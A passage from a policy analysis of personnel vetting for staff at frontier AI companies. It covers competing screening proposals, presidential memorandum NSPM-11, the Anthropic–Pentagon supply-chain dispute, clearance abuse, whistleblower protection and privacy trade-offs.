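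California law hinders the foreign-influence checks a company would most want. An employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let them request a copy of the report. Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security in July 2026, cite Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage. He told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent such checks, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

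The task force says the private path would benefit greatly from information shared by the government, which suggests a compromise. The company could handle the questionnaires, interviews and monitoring, and an agency could check a short list of names against its files. Khawam and Schnabel favour a similar arrangement, in which the government keeps the sensitive information and sends the company a recommendation about access. The company would benefit from the intelligence files without anyone undergoing a full clearance investigation.

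If the agency recommends against an employee without giving a reason, the company cannot tell whether the agency has found a spy, confused two people with the same name or taken a dislike to the employee. Few companies would ignore such a warning, so in practice the recommendation would work as a veto.

### Which jobs do the proposals cover?

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) proposed that two federal agencies develop screening for AI staff with access to sensitive systems. It said this might require exceptions to employment law and cited the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. The table compares this plan with the two from 2026.

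| Proposal | Who it covers | Type of check | The government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo | Staff with access to sensitive systems | Screening that balances security with fast hiring | Develops the screening; speeds up clearances for key staff so that they can receive secret warnings |
| Khawam and Schnabel | Mainly foreign employees, according to their access | Checks of status and official lists for most; a review of foreign contacts for those who query unreleased models or run weapons and cyber tests; closer scrutiny for the few who could move weights or disable safeguards | Helps with the checks and recommends who should have access |
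| Gekker and colleagues | Employees and contractors who handle weights, training data, private code, new algorithms or research that affects national security | Several levels of clearance, or parts of the investigation without a clearance | Supports vetting and monitoring; shares intelligence |

All three would cover people who can access the weights. They differ mainly over researchers. At the invented company with 5,000 employees, Khawam and Schnabel would probably apply their closest scrutiny mostly to the 130 custodians and administrators. Gekker and colleagues would add the 250 people who hold top insights, and perhaps much of the research department. None of the three singles out chief executives, although they can override everyone else.

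Khawam and Schnabel argue against excluding people by nationality. They cite an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. They would base screening on a rule in US arms-export law, under which employers look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or business ties. Nationality alone does not bar someone from controlled material. This is fairer than a ban and probably more accurate. But a scheme aimed mainly at foreign staff would overlook an American who spied for a foreign service, as Ames did for Moscow.

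The overlap between the proposals is weaker support than it looks, because some of the same people worked on several of them. Nevo is a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*, and Gekker contributed to the SL5 draft. *AI Security Priorities* also ranked vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness and left it out of its ten most important priorities. Only 14 people took part in the workshop that scored the priorities, so the exact rank means little.

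The case for government vetting is strongest for roles in which a spy could do great damage despite the company's other controls. These are people who can copy or release the weights, administrators who can switch off safeguards, and researchers who know a whole training method. The case is weak for a researcher who gets only small results from a restricted system, because a spy in that job would gain little. The head of security may need a clearance for a different reason, to hear what the government knows about a threat.

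### What has the president ordered?

Memorandum NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave defence, energy and intelligence agencies until 3 October to develop partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships "may include" six kinds of help, among them "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence and protecting data centres. An agency could therefore obey the order without helping to vet anyone.

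The memorandum does not specify which jobs qualify, which records agencies may search, who decides or what a company should do about a bad result. It also creates no right enforceable against the government, so an engineer who lost access after an unfavourable check could not rely on the memorandum to challenge the result.

The same document also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One policy is that no company should be able to disable or prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. A developer that sold models to an agency and also relied on it for vetting would have two reasons to avoid conflict with that agency.

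Government help that is officially voluntary can become hard to refuse. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* described the government's early-access scheme for new models in August, when it had no published criteria or timelines. Developers probably went along with the scheme because resisting would have been worse for them. A vetting service run in the same way could spread from the staff who safeguard model weights to whole research teams without a new law.

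### Could officials choose a company's staff?

A president has already used clearances against a critic's colleagues. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Christopher Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA who had defended the integrity of the 2020 election. The order also suspended clearances at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked, pending a review. The White House accused Krebs of abusing his office to suppress opposing views. Krebs resigned from the company a week after the order. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business.

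An AI developer could be far more exposed to clearance suspensions than SentinelOne was. If the law required a clearance to handle weights, suspending 20 custodians would leave the company unable to move its own model. Limiting the requirement to a narrow list of jobs would not prevent this, because the list would cover the people the company needs most. A better safeguard would require officials to give reasons for suspending each person and bar them from suspending a group because of where its members work.

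Officials could also apply pressure by delaying vetting decisions without giving a reason. Deadlines would help, and staff could get temporary access under close supervision if the government missed one. Developers could publish their average waiting times and refusal rates, so outsiders could ask why if one company's staff waited three months and another's waited a year.

Khawam and Schnabel cite a report in The Information that government officials had also considered a broader restriction, barring foreign employees of American developers from the most advanced models. A June executive order omitted the idea after the industry objected.

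### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how quickly a policy disagreement can become a security finding. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit any lawful use. On 24 February he gave the company three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in his department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk.

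The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. It has a real concern, since a commander may not want to depend on software whose supplier can restrict its use. Anthropic says the government is punishing it for disagreeing. Its lawyer told judges in May that the supply-risk label is normally for companies from hostile countries, and that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

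Courts have ruled differently on two designations of Anthropic made under different laws. In August a federal judge in California blocked one of them as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. The government then argued that the ruling did not affect the second designation, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk.

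On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The September ruling stands until the court acts.

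Neither designation was a vetting decision, and officials who investigate individuals follow written guidelines that Hegseth did not have to apply. But the government cited Anthropic's foreign employees as a security risk during the litigation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most US background investigations, is also part of the Pentagon, and under Nevo's plan it would help design the screening of AI staff. If the agency had also been deciding the cases of Anthropic's custodians in March, the company could reasonably have doubted that they would get a fair hearing.

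Those decisions should therefore belong to an office that does not buy AI models. Even then, politics may influence them. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre is formally independent, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A statutory office whose director the president could not easily dismiss would be better protected, though the courts might not accept that limit on the president's power.

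### Critics and whistleblowers

Vetting can also silence critics, including those who make a company more secure. AsiaOne reported that OpenAI employees warned executives and the board about weak security, arguing that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information relatively easily. Someone in their position might stay quiet if being labeled "disgruntled" could make them lose their clearance, and with it the chance to work at any leading developer.

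Leopold Aschenbrenner's departure from OpenAI shows how hard it can be to judge whether an employee is a security risk. He says he sent the board a memo on poor security and was warned for it, and that the company later dismissed him over an alleged leak. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. Under a vetting scheme, the company might have had to report the alleged leak to the government. An investigator would then have had to decide whether he had been careless with secrets or had only displeased his employer, and that finding could have affected his next job.

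Federal law already prohibits agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for certain disclosures, but Congress designed that protection mainly for reports of misconduct in government. A scheme for AI companies would need to protect staff who report security or safety problems to the board, a regulator or Congress. It should also penalise managers who knowingly make false reports about an employee. Neither rule would protect someone who gave real secrets to a newspaper.

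An appeal protects against a biased decision only if the hearing is fair. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Robert Oppenheimer's clearance after a hearing that dealt partly with his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The government withheld some of the evidence from his lawyers. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary voided the decision because the process had been flawed. If an employee of an AI developer is refused clearance, someone outside the office that made the decision should hear the appeal. If some evidence must stay secret, a cleared lawyer could examine it and argue the employee's side, as special advocates do in some British national security cases.

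### Privacy

A full investigation produces a file on a person's debts, relationships and health. Some people may avoid treatment for depression for fear it will count against them, even though people are rarely refused for that reason alone. The investigation also covers relatives and friends who did not apply to be vetted.

Private vetting may give an employer more leverage over its staff than government vetting would. A federal agency does not normally show the employer what it found, whereas a company that ran its own Private SF-86 would hold the answers itself. A manager who knew that an engineer had large debts could guess that she would not resign over a poor pay rise. The company could reduce this risk by having an outside firm keep the files and report only the result, and by deleting the answers of people it did not hire.

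Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress override California's disclosure rules for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. That would allow counterintelligence checks, but employees couldn't correct mistakes in reports they weren't allowed to see. Congress could limit the exception to the counterintelligence findings and let employees see the rest, so they could correct errors such as a credit record that belongs to someone else.

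Keeping the list of jobs short protects privacy more than any of these rules, and it also reduces the number of wrong decisions. Suppose 0.5 per cent of staff are compromised, and investigators detect half of them but wrongly refuse 2 per cent of everyone else. If the invented company required clearance for 1,550 people, investigators would catch about four compromised employees and wrongly refuse about 31 loyal ones. If it required clearance only for its 135 custodians, administrators and leaders, investigators would wrongly refuse about three.

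### False confidence

In the larger group, about four compromised people would also pass, and they would have the government's approval. Colleagues may ask fewer questions of someone with a clearance, and a manager may give them wider access because of it. Gekker and colleagues therefore want companies to keep applying the need-to-know rule to cleared staff.

The greater danger is that a company whose staff now have clearances drops a control that works better than vetting. In the earlier example of 20 weight custodians, replacing the two-person rule with vetting would raise the risk of theft from 1.7 per cent to about 9.5 per cent.

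Vetting would also have done little about the shared code that worried OpenAI's staff, because the problem was how much each person could see. A government could offer vetting only to companies that narrow access, and refuse to investigate anyone until the company has shown why that person needs access.
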